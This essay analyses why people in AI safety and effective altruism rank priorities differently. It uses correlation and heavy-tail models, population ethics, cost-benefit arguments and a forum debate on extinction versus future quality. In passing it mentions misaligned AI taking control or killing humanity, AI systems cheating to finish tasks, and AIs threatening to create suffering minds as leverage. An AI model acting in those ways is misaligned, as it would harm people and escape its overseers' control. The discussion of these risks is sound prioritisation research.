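When A and B have different favourites, B's can still be good by A's values. Out of 1,000 projects with normally distributed scores, the best is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If B's favourite goes ahead instead of A's, A can expect it to score r × 3.24, where r is the correlation between their scores. At r = 0.9 that is 2.92, so A gets 90% of the gain over an average project that A's own favourite would have provided. At r = 0.5 it is 1.62, or half the gain, and only about one project in twenty would have been better for A. Gwern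 warns against judging whether two measures agree by whether they share a top choice, since even measures with a correlation of 0.9999 will have different top choices if the list is long enough.

The loss is much larger if a few projects are worth far more than the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a project's value is normally distributed, is a simple way to represent this. If the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 2, a project that scores x is worth e^(2x) times as much as the median project. The best of 1,000 projects is then worth about 650 times the median, and the top 1% hold about 37% of the total value.

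This change does not alter either side's ranking, so the chance of a shared favourite stays the same. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, point out that this chance depends only on how the two measures vary together, and not on how heavy either tail is. But the tails do affect the price of disagreement. The share of its own best result that A typically keeps when B's favourite goes ahead is

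e^(−σ × (1 − r) × 3.24)

| Correlation between the two sides | Share kept, normal values | Share kept, lognormal, σ = 1 | Share kept, lognormal, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 38% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 4% |

With the same small disagreement (r = 0.9), A loses 10% of the possible gain when values are normal and about half when σ is 2. For A to keep 90% of the gain in the last column, the two sides would need a correlation of about 0.984. So heavy tails, more than imperfect correlation, make the loss from divergence large.

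These numbers assume that every project costs the same and can absorb the whole grant. The lognormal columns show typical results. Averages are higher because B's favourite is occasionally extremely valuable to A too. Measured against the same benchmark, the averages in the last column would be about 76% at r = 0.9 and 18% at r = 0.5. In the lognormal columns, r is the correlation between the logarithms of the values. The correlation between the values themselves is lower, about 0.66 when r is 0.9 and σ is 2.

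The most doubtful simplification is the use of lognormal values, which are always positive. Some of the most bitter disputes in AI safety are about whether a project does harm, and in those disputes the other side's preferred project could leave A worse off than if nobody had funded anything.

### When a compromise works

The two sides might instead look for a project that both like. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, niplav writes that whether a good one exists depends on the shape of the set of options. In niplav's example, the options for helping wild animals vary in popularity and effectiveness. If the options are plotted on those two measures, the ones that matter are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other option beats them on one measure without being worse on the other.

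When both measures are normally distributed, the frontier bulges outwards and some options do well on both, such as sterilising stray dogs or finding less painful rat poisons. When both are lognormally distributed, the frontier curves inwards. Options that do extremely well on one measure are far ahead of those that do moderately well on both, so niplav recommends optimising fully for one measure. When one measure is normally distributed and the other lognormally, the frontier is nearly straight.

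In the earlier model, if two sides choose the project with the highest sum of their normal scores, that project's score averages √((1 + r)/2) × 3.24 for each side. When values are lognormal, this is also the project with the highest product of the two sides' values.

| Correlation | Normal: other side's favourite | Normal: compromise | Lognormal, σ = 2: other side's favourite | Lognormal, σ = 2: compromise |
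|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 71% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% | 4% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 52% | 85% |

(Each figure is the share that one side keeps of its own best result.)

If the two sides instead split the money equally between their favourites, each would keep 75% at r = 0.5 with normal values, less than under the compromise. With lognormal values at the same correlation, each would keep 52% by splitting and 42% by compromising. But the compromise is better for lognormal values at r = 0.9, by 85% to 76%, and the two methods do equally well at a correlation of about 0.65. Heavy tails are therefore a good reason to avoid a compromise only when the two sides disagree a lot.

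One reader of niplav's essay objected that anyone who draws two measures on the same chart has already decided how to compare them. The table avoids this by measuring each side against its own best result, but that is also a choice, which treats the two sides' losses as equally important. A reader also commented that other people may already have taken the options that do well on both measures. Projects that appeal to everyone in AI safety probably find money easily, so those still short of funds may be the ones only one side likes.

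A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a similar approach for a person torn between moral views. That person could scale the views so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, then choose the action whose lowest score under any view is highest. This rule would avoid both Richmond and Warm Springs.

### Are other people's ideal futures worthless?

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) takes the argument to its extreme. It starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky claims that human value is "fragile", meaning that a powerful AI with almost the right goals could produce a future with almost nothing good in it. For example, if its designers left out boredom, it might replay one perfect experience forever.

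The reasoning is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two sets of goals may agree on the options that people normally consider. A far more powerful optimiser searches a much larger set of options, where that agreement may break down. The best option by the slightly wrong goals would then be no better, by the right goals, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth about nothing.

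Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to AI. Humans' values also differ, and the argument as usually stated sets no limit on how small a difference can be fatal. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined, such as repeated bliss or life in a convincing simulation. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But Carlsmith suggests that, with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. Classical utilitarians might even disagree among themselves about which kind of pleasure to fill the universe with.

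One reply is that humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so they would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". But he does not accept the opposite conclusion, that everyone's ideal future is worthless to everyone else. A person who followed that reasoning consistently would trust nobody, not even the person they would become after reading a book or falling in love. He thinks many humans would make far better use of the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips.

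Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent who takes control of everything and optimises as hard as possible. Societies have never depended on everyone having the same values. They also rely on checks and balances, so that people don't have to depend on how their neighbours would use absolute power. In the earlier model, people who share power rarely have to live with someone else's top choice out of all possible futures. He adds that dividing power is not enough if everyone who holds it is indifferent to human welfare.

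People with similar values can rank the dangers differently if they disagree about how close other people's ideal futures are to their own. Someone who believes that most are close enough will worry mainly about AI takeover, while someone who doubts this, and expects whoever gains control first to determine the future, has reason to fear a human takeover almost as much.

### Extremes that coincide

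As the number of options grows, a shared favourite becomes ever less likely if scores are normally distributed, but this isn't true for every pair of related measures. Dombry and colleagues studied weather, where a single storm can produce the wettest day on record at several stations. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance of this approaches a fixed value as the records grow longer. That value can be anything from zero to one, and is zero only if the extremes become independent. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of financial markets, where sectors move fairly separately in ordinary times but crash together.

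Two sides rate the same option highest when a factor that matters to both can take extreme values. Suppose a project's value to each side is its team's skill multiplied by how well its subject fits that side's concerns. If a few teams are hundreds of times better than the rest, while fit varies only by a factor of two or three, both sides may well choose the same team. The essay *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026) adds that success in one field can lead to success in another. Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles made him famous, which brought him film roles, which helped him become governor of California. An organisation that succeeds at research might similarly gain the reputation and staff to succeed at policy. If Dickens is right that a pause would help with several dangers, people who rank those dangers differently could all choose it as their top priority.

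Short lists also make agreement more likely. Nobody in AI safety chooses among 1,000 organisations, and Dickens's earlier report covered 77. An even chance of a shared favourite requires a correlation of about 0.90 with 77 options, but only 0.43 with three. With lognormal values, a short list also reduces the loss from disagreement. At σ = 2 and r = 0.5, A typically keeps 21% of its best result with ten projects, compared with 4% with 1,000.

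A comment under *Why the tails come apart* explains that selection can reverse a correlation, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, are positively correlated across all pupils. They may be negatively correlated within one school, because schools tend to admit pupils with similar totals, so pupils who are weaker in one subject tend to be stronger in the other. Similarly, donors who discuss only the organisations that survived an earlier round of selection may seem to have opposed values, even if they would agree about nearly all the organisations that were rejected.

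Another objection is that people can trade, each supporting what the other cares about most, so neither has to accept the other's favourite for nothing in return. Lewis also doubted that his argument was of much practical use. A donor may know that some other charity is probably better without knowing which one, so the top-rated charity is still the best bet. Lewis thought the argument might justify spreading money more widely, but should mainly make people less confident.

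### Rankings of AI projects

The statistics can explain why close allies fund different organisations. People whose scores are highly correlated can have different favourites and still rate each other's highly. This fits the 2026 forum post that urged donors to choose advocacy but also praised Redwood, MATS and BlueDot. The statistics do less to explain the conflict between Anthropic and the protesters outside its offices, who consider the company's work dangerous. If the two sides' scores were highly correlated, each side's favourite would be near the top of the other's list. If it is near the bottom, they must disagree about something large, such as whether a careful company at the front of the field slows an AI race or speeds it up.

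Heavy tails may also affect some groups more than others. For example, people who expect most future suffering to come from a few scenarios may see nearly all the value in a few projects, and would lose much of that value if the money went elsewhere.

All of this depends on r, σ and the behaviour of the extremes, which nobody has measured well for AI projects. In the nearest attempt, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted to compare the value of nine grants. Many of them assigned most of the value to one grant and thought several others nearly worthless. One gave 71% of the total to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, 3.3 times as much as to the second-ranked grant. For nine lognormal values, a gap of that size would be typical if σ were about 2. But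 this figure rests on one person's opinions of nine grants, which may differ from the grants' actual value.

A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, who works at MATS, guessed that impact might vary even more widely among very sharp technical researchers, by a factor of 10,000 or more. The commenter also wrote that MATS mentors seldom compete for the same top applicants. This looks like similar criteria picking different top candidates, but the mentors may simply need different skills for different projects.

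After an hour of discussion, the ranges given by Sempere's participants mostly overlapped. But some ranges were so wide that the overlap is weak evidence of agreement. For the Oxford grant, one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another included negative values. Any agreement may also have come from learning the same facts or from pressure to conform.

Before the discussion, five of the six researchers had valued the grants by two methods. In the first, they compared the grants in pairs. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Sempere was surprised that a researcher's two estimated ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. Errors of that size would lower the correlation between two donors' estimates even if the donors had identical values.

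## Should preventing extinction come before preventing other disasters?

In the invented example of a weighted sum, a donor gave extinction 100 times the weight of a recoverable catastrophe. The number of deaths can't justify that ratio if the recoverable catastrophe kills nearly everyone, because extinction would kill only slightly more people. The extra weight has to come from the future that extinction would cut off, and people disagree about how much that future is worth.

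### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction may prevent most of civilisation's history from happening.

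He thought two groups would agree with him, for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The second group cares little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. People can therefore put extinction far above other disasters without being utilitarians.

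*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison. Its smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people, which made recovery more plausible. Some participants were given other versions, such as one about zebras or one in which the catastrophe caused sterility instead of death. The table shows how many thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

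| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

(The figures leave out participants who did not rank no catastrophe best and 100% worst.)

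Schubert and his co-authors concluded that people think mainly of the victims and tend to overlook the long term unless someone mentions it. They also gave the basic version to people who called existential risk their most important cause, and 24 of 28 gave Parfit's answer. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many people in this field assign different moral weights than the public does.

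### Population ethics, recovery and the quality of the future

On the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, so every extra happy life makes the world better. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone with a person-affecting view would still be horrified by a war that killed eight billion people. But a contributor to *Discussion Thread*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, would not consider it a great moral catastrophe if humanity died out through falling birth rates.

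Another participant asked why it would be wrong to create someone who spent their whole life in agony if existence can't be better or worse for a person than non-existence. The contributor replied that creating a person and making that person happy are separate acts, and only the second is good. A child whose parents abandon it at birth will probably have a short and miserable life, so he thought it reasonable to avoid creating unhappy people without wanting to create happy ones.

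A simple model shows how much depends on this dispute. Let N be the number of people alive now, about 8 billion, and let V be the value of all future lives, with one present life as the unit. Let q be the chance that the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild and get the whole of that future. Assume that peace secures V for certain. Then

loss from peace to the 99% war = 0.99N + (1 − q) × V

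further loss from the 99% war to extinction = 0.01N + q × V

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives 10^16 as a typical low estimate of the number of future lives. The table uses that figure wherever future lives count.

| Assumptions | Loss from peace to the 99% war | Further loss from the 99% war to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 7.9 billion | 0.08 billion |
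| Future lives count, recovery is certain | 7.9 billion | 10^16 |
| Future lives count, 30% chance of recovery | 7 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Future lives are as bad as present lives are good, recovery is certain | 7.9 billion | −10^16 (a gain) |

In the second row, the step to extinction is more than a million times as bad as the step from peace to war. In the third, the total view no longer supports Parfit's ranking, because the 99% war probably destroys the future anyway. With V this large, the ranking changes when the chance of recovery falls below about one half. Someone who doubts that civilisation could recover therefore has reason to worry about very large disasters in general, and less reason to single out those that leave no survivors.

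The last row shows why the quality of the future matters. Some contributors to the thread feared that people would treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals, and one thought extra survival would only multiply the harm. Others expected people to keep extending their concern to more kinds of beings. Suffering-focused thinkers have further reasons to doubt that survival is good.

Some theories of population ethics lie between the two views. On one, each additional happy life adds value, but less than the one before. On the average view, new people improve the world only if they are better off than average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a philosophy paper about views of this kind, notes that avoiding an existential catastrophe could have negative value if future people would be worse off on average than the people our choices cannot affect.

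Person-affecting views can also favour improving the future over preventing extinction. One voter in the thread reasoned that preventing extinction helps only the billions who would otherwise die, while improving the future could help the vastly larger number of beings who will exist if humanity survives anyway.

### What governments could justify without any of this

Shulman and Thornley try to avoid the dispute in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules, justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations.

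Their programme for the United States includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and sewage for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at under $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI. They assume the programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

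With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The programme therefore reduces each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. American agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans already alive.

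The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given the evidence, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and on their other assumptions the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which imply a 1.85% risk over the decade from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, so the programme would have to remove only about a thirtieth of that risk to break even. If the risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

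Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the usual one from longtermists, people who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument goes too far, because voters would reject such a government.

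They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures would pass the cost-benefit test and additional measures partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the second chance, the safer laboratories would reduce the combined risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

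But "almost as much" refers to probability. On the total view, with 10^16 future lives, reducing the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion lives. A committed longtermist could accept everything Shulman and Thornley say about diminishing returns and still think that reducing the remaining risk is worth far more than a government could spend under the test.

Cost-benefit analysis also ranks the dangers differently than longtermism does. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save lives soon but less effective at preventing extinction, so a longtermist with the same budget would move money to AI and pandemics. Cost-benefit analysis also gives little support to building refuges where a small group could survive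 a disaster and rebuild, because refuges would save only a few of the people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral beliefs. If each American would pay $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. They argue that longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not press governments to spend more than citizens will support.

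It may be difficult to persuade the public that preventing extinction should come first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that Americans ranked it sixth of eight public goals, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet 63% of an earlier sample had agreed that it should be society's highest priority when the question mentioned no other goals. In an experiment, the researchers asked some participants to consider the death of everyone in a city of a million before considering human extinction. This lowered the median probability at which they thought extinction deserved top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not significantly change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems.

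The cost-benefit argument can show that a government programme is worth its price, but not where a donor's next dollar does the most good. And because the calculation values only the deaths avoided, preventing a dictatorship that killed few people would count for almost nothing, even if the dictatorship would have lasted a million years.

### A shift towards disasters that leave people alive

Many longtermists now worry about that kind of dictatorship. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that a decade ago people who cared about the distant future very often focused on events that would kill everyone. She now sees much more concern about dangers such as extreme concentration of power in human hands, and found little written explanation for the change.

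Michelle Hutchinson, herself a longtermist, has a strong intuition in favour of the older priority, preventing extinction. Most actions lose their effect over the years, and almost all do over millennia, but extinction is an obvious exception because it is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney make a similar point when they distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism. They say the standard argument supports spending more to counter a few technological dangers, but the claim that there are many other good ways to improve the far future requires more speculative reasoning about very long chains of cause and effect.

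Whether people put extinction first affects what they work on. A pause in AI development or better protection for whistleblowers would help against many dangers, but work on engineered pandemics appeals mainly to people worried about extinction. Hutchinson also thinks that misaligned AI is more likely than a human dictator to kill everyone, since most human goals are easier to achieve with other people around.

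She asked people why priorities had changed, and three of their reasons concern the world:

- Alignment looks more promising. AI systems can often work out what people want from a short and vague request, and when their goals do differ, the goals tend to be recognisable, such as cheating to finish a task. More people also work on alignment, so one more may add less.
- AI has advanced continuously and fairly fast. If superintelligence appeared within days, nobody would have time to seize it, and over many decades governments could adapt. At the present speed, a few people may have time to plan a takeover before institutions can respond.
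- American government looks less able to prevent a takeover. The federal government has opposed safety laws for AI and shown less respect for the separation of powers than she would have expected.

She also lists influences that could have changed people's minds without giving them good reasons. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of people in the industry vivid. Political division in the United States made democracy feel more urgent. The coalition concerned about AI also grew to include many people who find a power grab more believable than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to talk about power.

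Hutchinson gives somewhat more priority than before to dangers that people would survive, but worries that she is partly following the mood around her. She also questions her intuition that effects fade over time, because evidence from human history may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence. Immortal rulers could make a dictatorship last, but new technology has often overturned those in power.

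Several readers suggested that people's opinions had changed less than the makeup of the AI safety field, which used to attract mostly longtermists and now attracts many people who aren't. Another reader thought those most worried about extinction might simply have stopped using the word "longtermist". Tobias Häberli agreed that there had been a shift over the previous two years, but remembered more discussion of positive visions of the future ten years earlier. On his account, the strong focus on extinction two or three years before the essay was unusual.

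### MacAskill's reply

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, replied to Hutchinson that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", and mostly not about extinction in the sense that matters for the long term. An AI that took control would almost certainly settle space. Even if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

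He estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance that an event by then would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation, though somewhat less if the effect also had to be predictable. He said AI safety still received perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work to prevent AI-enabled human takeover. An informal poll he ran at a summit supported the same conclusion.

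The priority depends on the size of each event as well as its probability. A 1% chance of losing everything reduces the future's expected value by 1%. A 50% chance of an event that changes the future's value by a fraction c changes the expected value by 0.5 × c, which is the larger amount if c is above 2%. That is a low threshold for anyone who thinks the future could vary enormously in quality. But tractability matters too, and Hutchinson's doubts about lasting effects apply to it.

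Readers questioned the probabilities too. One asked whether MacAskill had considered weapons that nobody has yet invented, or mirror life, which someone might create before human-level AI. Mirror life means synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Tristan Katz doubted that humans would survive an AI takeover, since he found the arguments that AI would probably kill everyone fairly convincing. MacAskill put the chance that humanity would survive past 2100 after a takeover at above 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He reasoned that present civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so humanity would survive if even a few AI systems had a slight wish to keep some humans alive, out of nostalgia or to honour a promise. Another reader, Linch, thought a takeover would probably kill either under 5% of people or over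 95%.

Other readers disputed the idea that preventing extinction has a uniquely lasting effect. Ben Millwood pointed out that surviving this decade matters for the distant future only if the danger later falls to almost nothing and stays there. If the chance of extinction remained at one in six every century, humanity could expect only about five more full centuries. At 10 billion births a century, V would be around 50 billion lives instead of 10^16. People who expect the danger to fall often say that settling other planets would make humanity too scattered to destroy. Millwood replied that settlement might also preserve ideas and institutions, including bad ones, so extinction would not be unique in having a lasting effect.

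Vasco Grilo doubted that a donation has permanent effects even when it contributes to a permanent change. If the European Union permanently bans battery cages for hens, a particular campaign may only have brought the ban forward by perhaps three to ten years, because others would have won it eventually. The same reasoning applies to spending on preventing extinction or dictatorship. The benefits of that spending can be astronomical only if it prevents something that nobody else would have prevented later.

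### The "Better Futures" argument

Forethought's 2025 series *Better Futures* makes a related case for working on the quality of the future as well as on survival. Rafael Ruiz, another of Hutchinson's readers, explained the argument by contrasting two views of utopia. People with an "easygoing" view think humanity would achieve most of the possible value if it survived and people had good lives. People with a "fussy" view think only a narrow set of futures comes close to the best, so survivors would probably miss most of that value even without a visible disaster. They might settle space under bad rules, for instance, or never create the happy digital minds that would have made the future much better.

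Suppose the chance of survival is 90% and extinction is worth nothing. The figures below are invented and give the expected value of the future as a share of the best possible value.

| View | Value now | If extinction risk fell to zero | If survivors always reached the best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing: survivors reach 95% of the best | 85.5% | 95% | 90% |
| Fussy: survivors reach 20% of the best | 18% | 20% | 90% |

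On the easygoing view, extinction is the larger problem. On the fussy view, ending all extinction risk adds two points, the same as helping survivors reach about 22% of the best future instead of 20%. Two people who agree on every probability can have opposite priorities if one has more demanding values than the other.

The argument also depends on today's choices having lasting effects, because otherwise later generations could correct them. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the Forethought essay in the series that uses the example of Stalin's copies, argues that these effects could last. One of Hutchinson's readers expected the first missions to other galaxies to permanently set the values of whatever grew from them. Hutchinson replied that later, faster ships might overtake the early ones.

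Hutchinson accepts that the gap between ordinary survival and utopia matters, but says Ben Garfinkel was already arguing in the late 2010s that this gap might be much larger than the one between extinction and ordinary survival. Someone who had known the argument for years had no new reason to change their mind in 2025, unless they had learned something about how easily people can lock in a good or bad future.

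### A vote that turned on a footnote

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the future if we survive. Members marked on a scale how far they agreed or disagreed that, "on the margin", reducing "the chance of our extinction" was better than increasing "the value of futures where we survive" (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025).

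A footnote defined "our" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. Under that definition, a misaligned AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not have caused "our extinction", so work to prevent it counted as improving futures where "we" survive.

In the *Discussion Thread*, a voter named Owen followed the footnote. He thought the danger from AI deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, because he counted nearly all work on that danger as improving the future. Another participant assumed he had misread the scale. A different voter thought the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, so he or she ignored it and agreed "fairly strongly". Under the ordinary meaning, preventing an AI from killing everyone clearly counts as preventing extinction. So two people who want to fund the same alignment research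 could vote on opposite sides.

The organiser suggested clarifying that an AI civilisation would count as survival only if its minds mattered morally. The three readings classify the same events differently.

| Event | Ordinary meaning | Footnote | Suggested clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen kills everyone and no intelligent life follows | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| AI kills everyone and builds a civilisation of conscious minds that matter morally | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
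| AI kills everyone and builds a civilisation without consciousness | Extinction | Survival | Extinction |
| AI takes control and humans live on | Survival | Survival | Survival |

Owen objected that the clarification made the question depend on a moral judgement, so people with different values might never agree on what counted as extinction. One voter already relied on such a judgement. He expected superintelligence to kill everyone soon unless people stopped its development, and he agreed with the statement because he thought the AI that replaced humanity would have no moral value.

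Owen proposed using four categories that MacAskill had suggested: ensuring that there is any future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. He would have put the first and last on one side and the middle two on the other. Most alignment research would then be on the same side as preventing a deadly pandemic, where many voters had assumed it was from the start.

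Better wording would not have settled the disagreement. Several voters thought that improving the future mattered at least as much as survival, but chose survival because they saw no reliable way to affect how well things go centuries ahead. Some prioritized survival so that wiser successors could choose a good future. One voter on the other side replied that keeping options open was not enough, because people might miss the best futures if nobody was working out how to reach them. Another worried that much of this work was a contest over whose values would prevail, since devoting 5% more of the universe to utilitarian aims would leave 5% less for everyone else's.

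## When does reducing suffering conflict with preventing extinction?

Some people in AI safety worry most that humanity, or whatever replaces it, will survive and cause suffering on an enormous scale. They support much of the same work as people who fear extinction, but not all of it. Preventing a deadly pandemic, for example, makes it more likely that humanity will one day settle space. Some moral views would count that settlement as a loss if too many of the beings living there suffered terribly. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers extinction and astronomical suffering together partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase the other.

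### Where extreme suffering could come from

Suffering can spread without anyone wanting it. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, gives the small precedent of factory farming, where farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat. Digital minds might suffer for similar reasons in an automated economy. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so artificial minds might also learn faster with something like pain. An advanced AI might simulate huge numbers of people to study psychology or predict its rivals' behavior, and game designers might put conscious characters into violent entertainment.

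The example of 10^25 unhappy individuals appears in a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who make a similar point about misaligned AI. A system with no concern for suffering might build worker robots, factories and simulations of the early Earth across many galaxies, and would accept any amount of suffering in them for a slight gain in efficiency.

Other scenarios involve deliberate harm. Baumann lists motives such as sadism, hatred of other groups and the desire for revenge, which would be far more dangerous if a ruler like Hitler or Stalin had advanced technology. Conflict between AI systems could be just as bad, even without hatred. If one AI cares about suffering and its rival does not, the rival can threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way, and might carry out the threat. Baumann worries less about natural causes, such as wild animals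 suffering on many planets, because nobody has seen signs of life elsewhere.

Each scenario is speculative, but Althaus and Gloor reply that only one has to come true. Ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one. But the scenarios may not be independent. Many require that digital minds can suffer, and if the chance of that is only 5%, the chance that at least one of those scenarios happens cannot exceed 5%, however many there are. Althaus and Gloor also admit that the same processes might create happy minds by accident.

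### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering. Apart from negative utilitarianism, most of these views also value other things, such as happiness or fairness.

One argument for these views starts with a world of very happy people and no suffering. If enough happiness can always make up for suffering, a world with a larger population in constant agony would be better, as long as it also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks it is a good reason to believe that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering. But that belief also has an awkward consequence, because someone who applied it consistently would prefer a mediocre world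 to a nearly perfect one with the tiniest risk of such suffering.

Each side also suspects the other of bias. Critics of suffering-focused ethics say people cannot grasp how good an astronomical number of happy lives would be. Defenders say evolution favoured creatures that believed their lives were worth living, whether or not that was true.

Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good outcomes more likely. The label depends on forecasts as well as values. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could still be downside-focused if they thought utopia was almost impossible to reach. Gloor estimates that a person is downside-focused if they think preventing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible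 happiness. At lower ratios, the label often depends on other details of the person's view.

To illustrate, he compares several futures: life on Earth continuing much as it is now, a paradise spread over many galaxies, and misery spread over many galaxies. Both sides think galactic misery is the worst of these. An upside-focused person sees the largest gap in value between present-day life and galactic paradise, while a downside-focused person sees it between present-day life and galactic misery.

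### One forecast, opposite conclusions

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, preventing extinction is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds the ratio at which that person thinks happiness makes up for suffering.

The forecast below is invented. It describes the future if humanity survives, and extinction counts as zero.

| Future | Chance | Units of happiness | Units of suffering |
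|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 4,200 | 40 |
| Mixed | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| Terrible | 10% | 0 | 300 |

On average, this future contains 500 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. If w is the moral weight of a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness, then

value of survival = 500 − 50 × w

A donor could fund a project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, or one that shifts one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the mixed one.

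| Weight of suffering (w) | Value of one more point of survival | Value of moving one point from terrible to mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 100 | −45 | 281 |

The table separates three claims that people sometimes confuse. A donor with a weight of 5 thinks that preventing extinction is good but deserves less effort than preventing suffering. A donor with a weight of 10 thinks preventing extinction has no clear value, and one with a weight of 100 thinks it does harm. All three would fund work to prevent the terrible future if the two projects cost the same.

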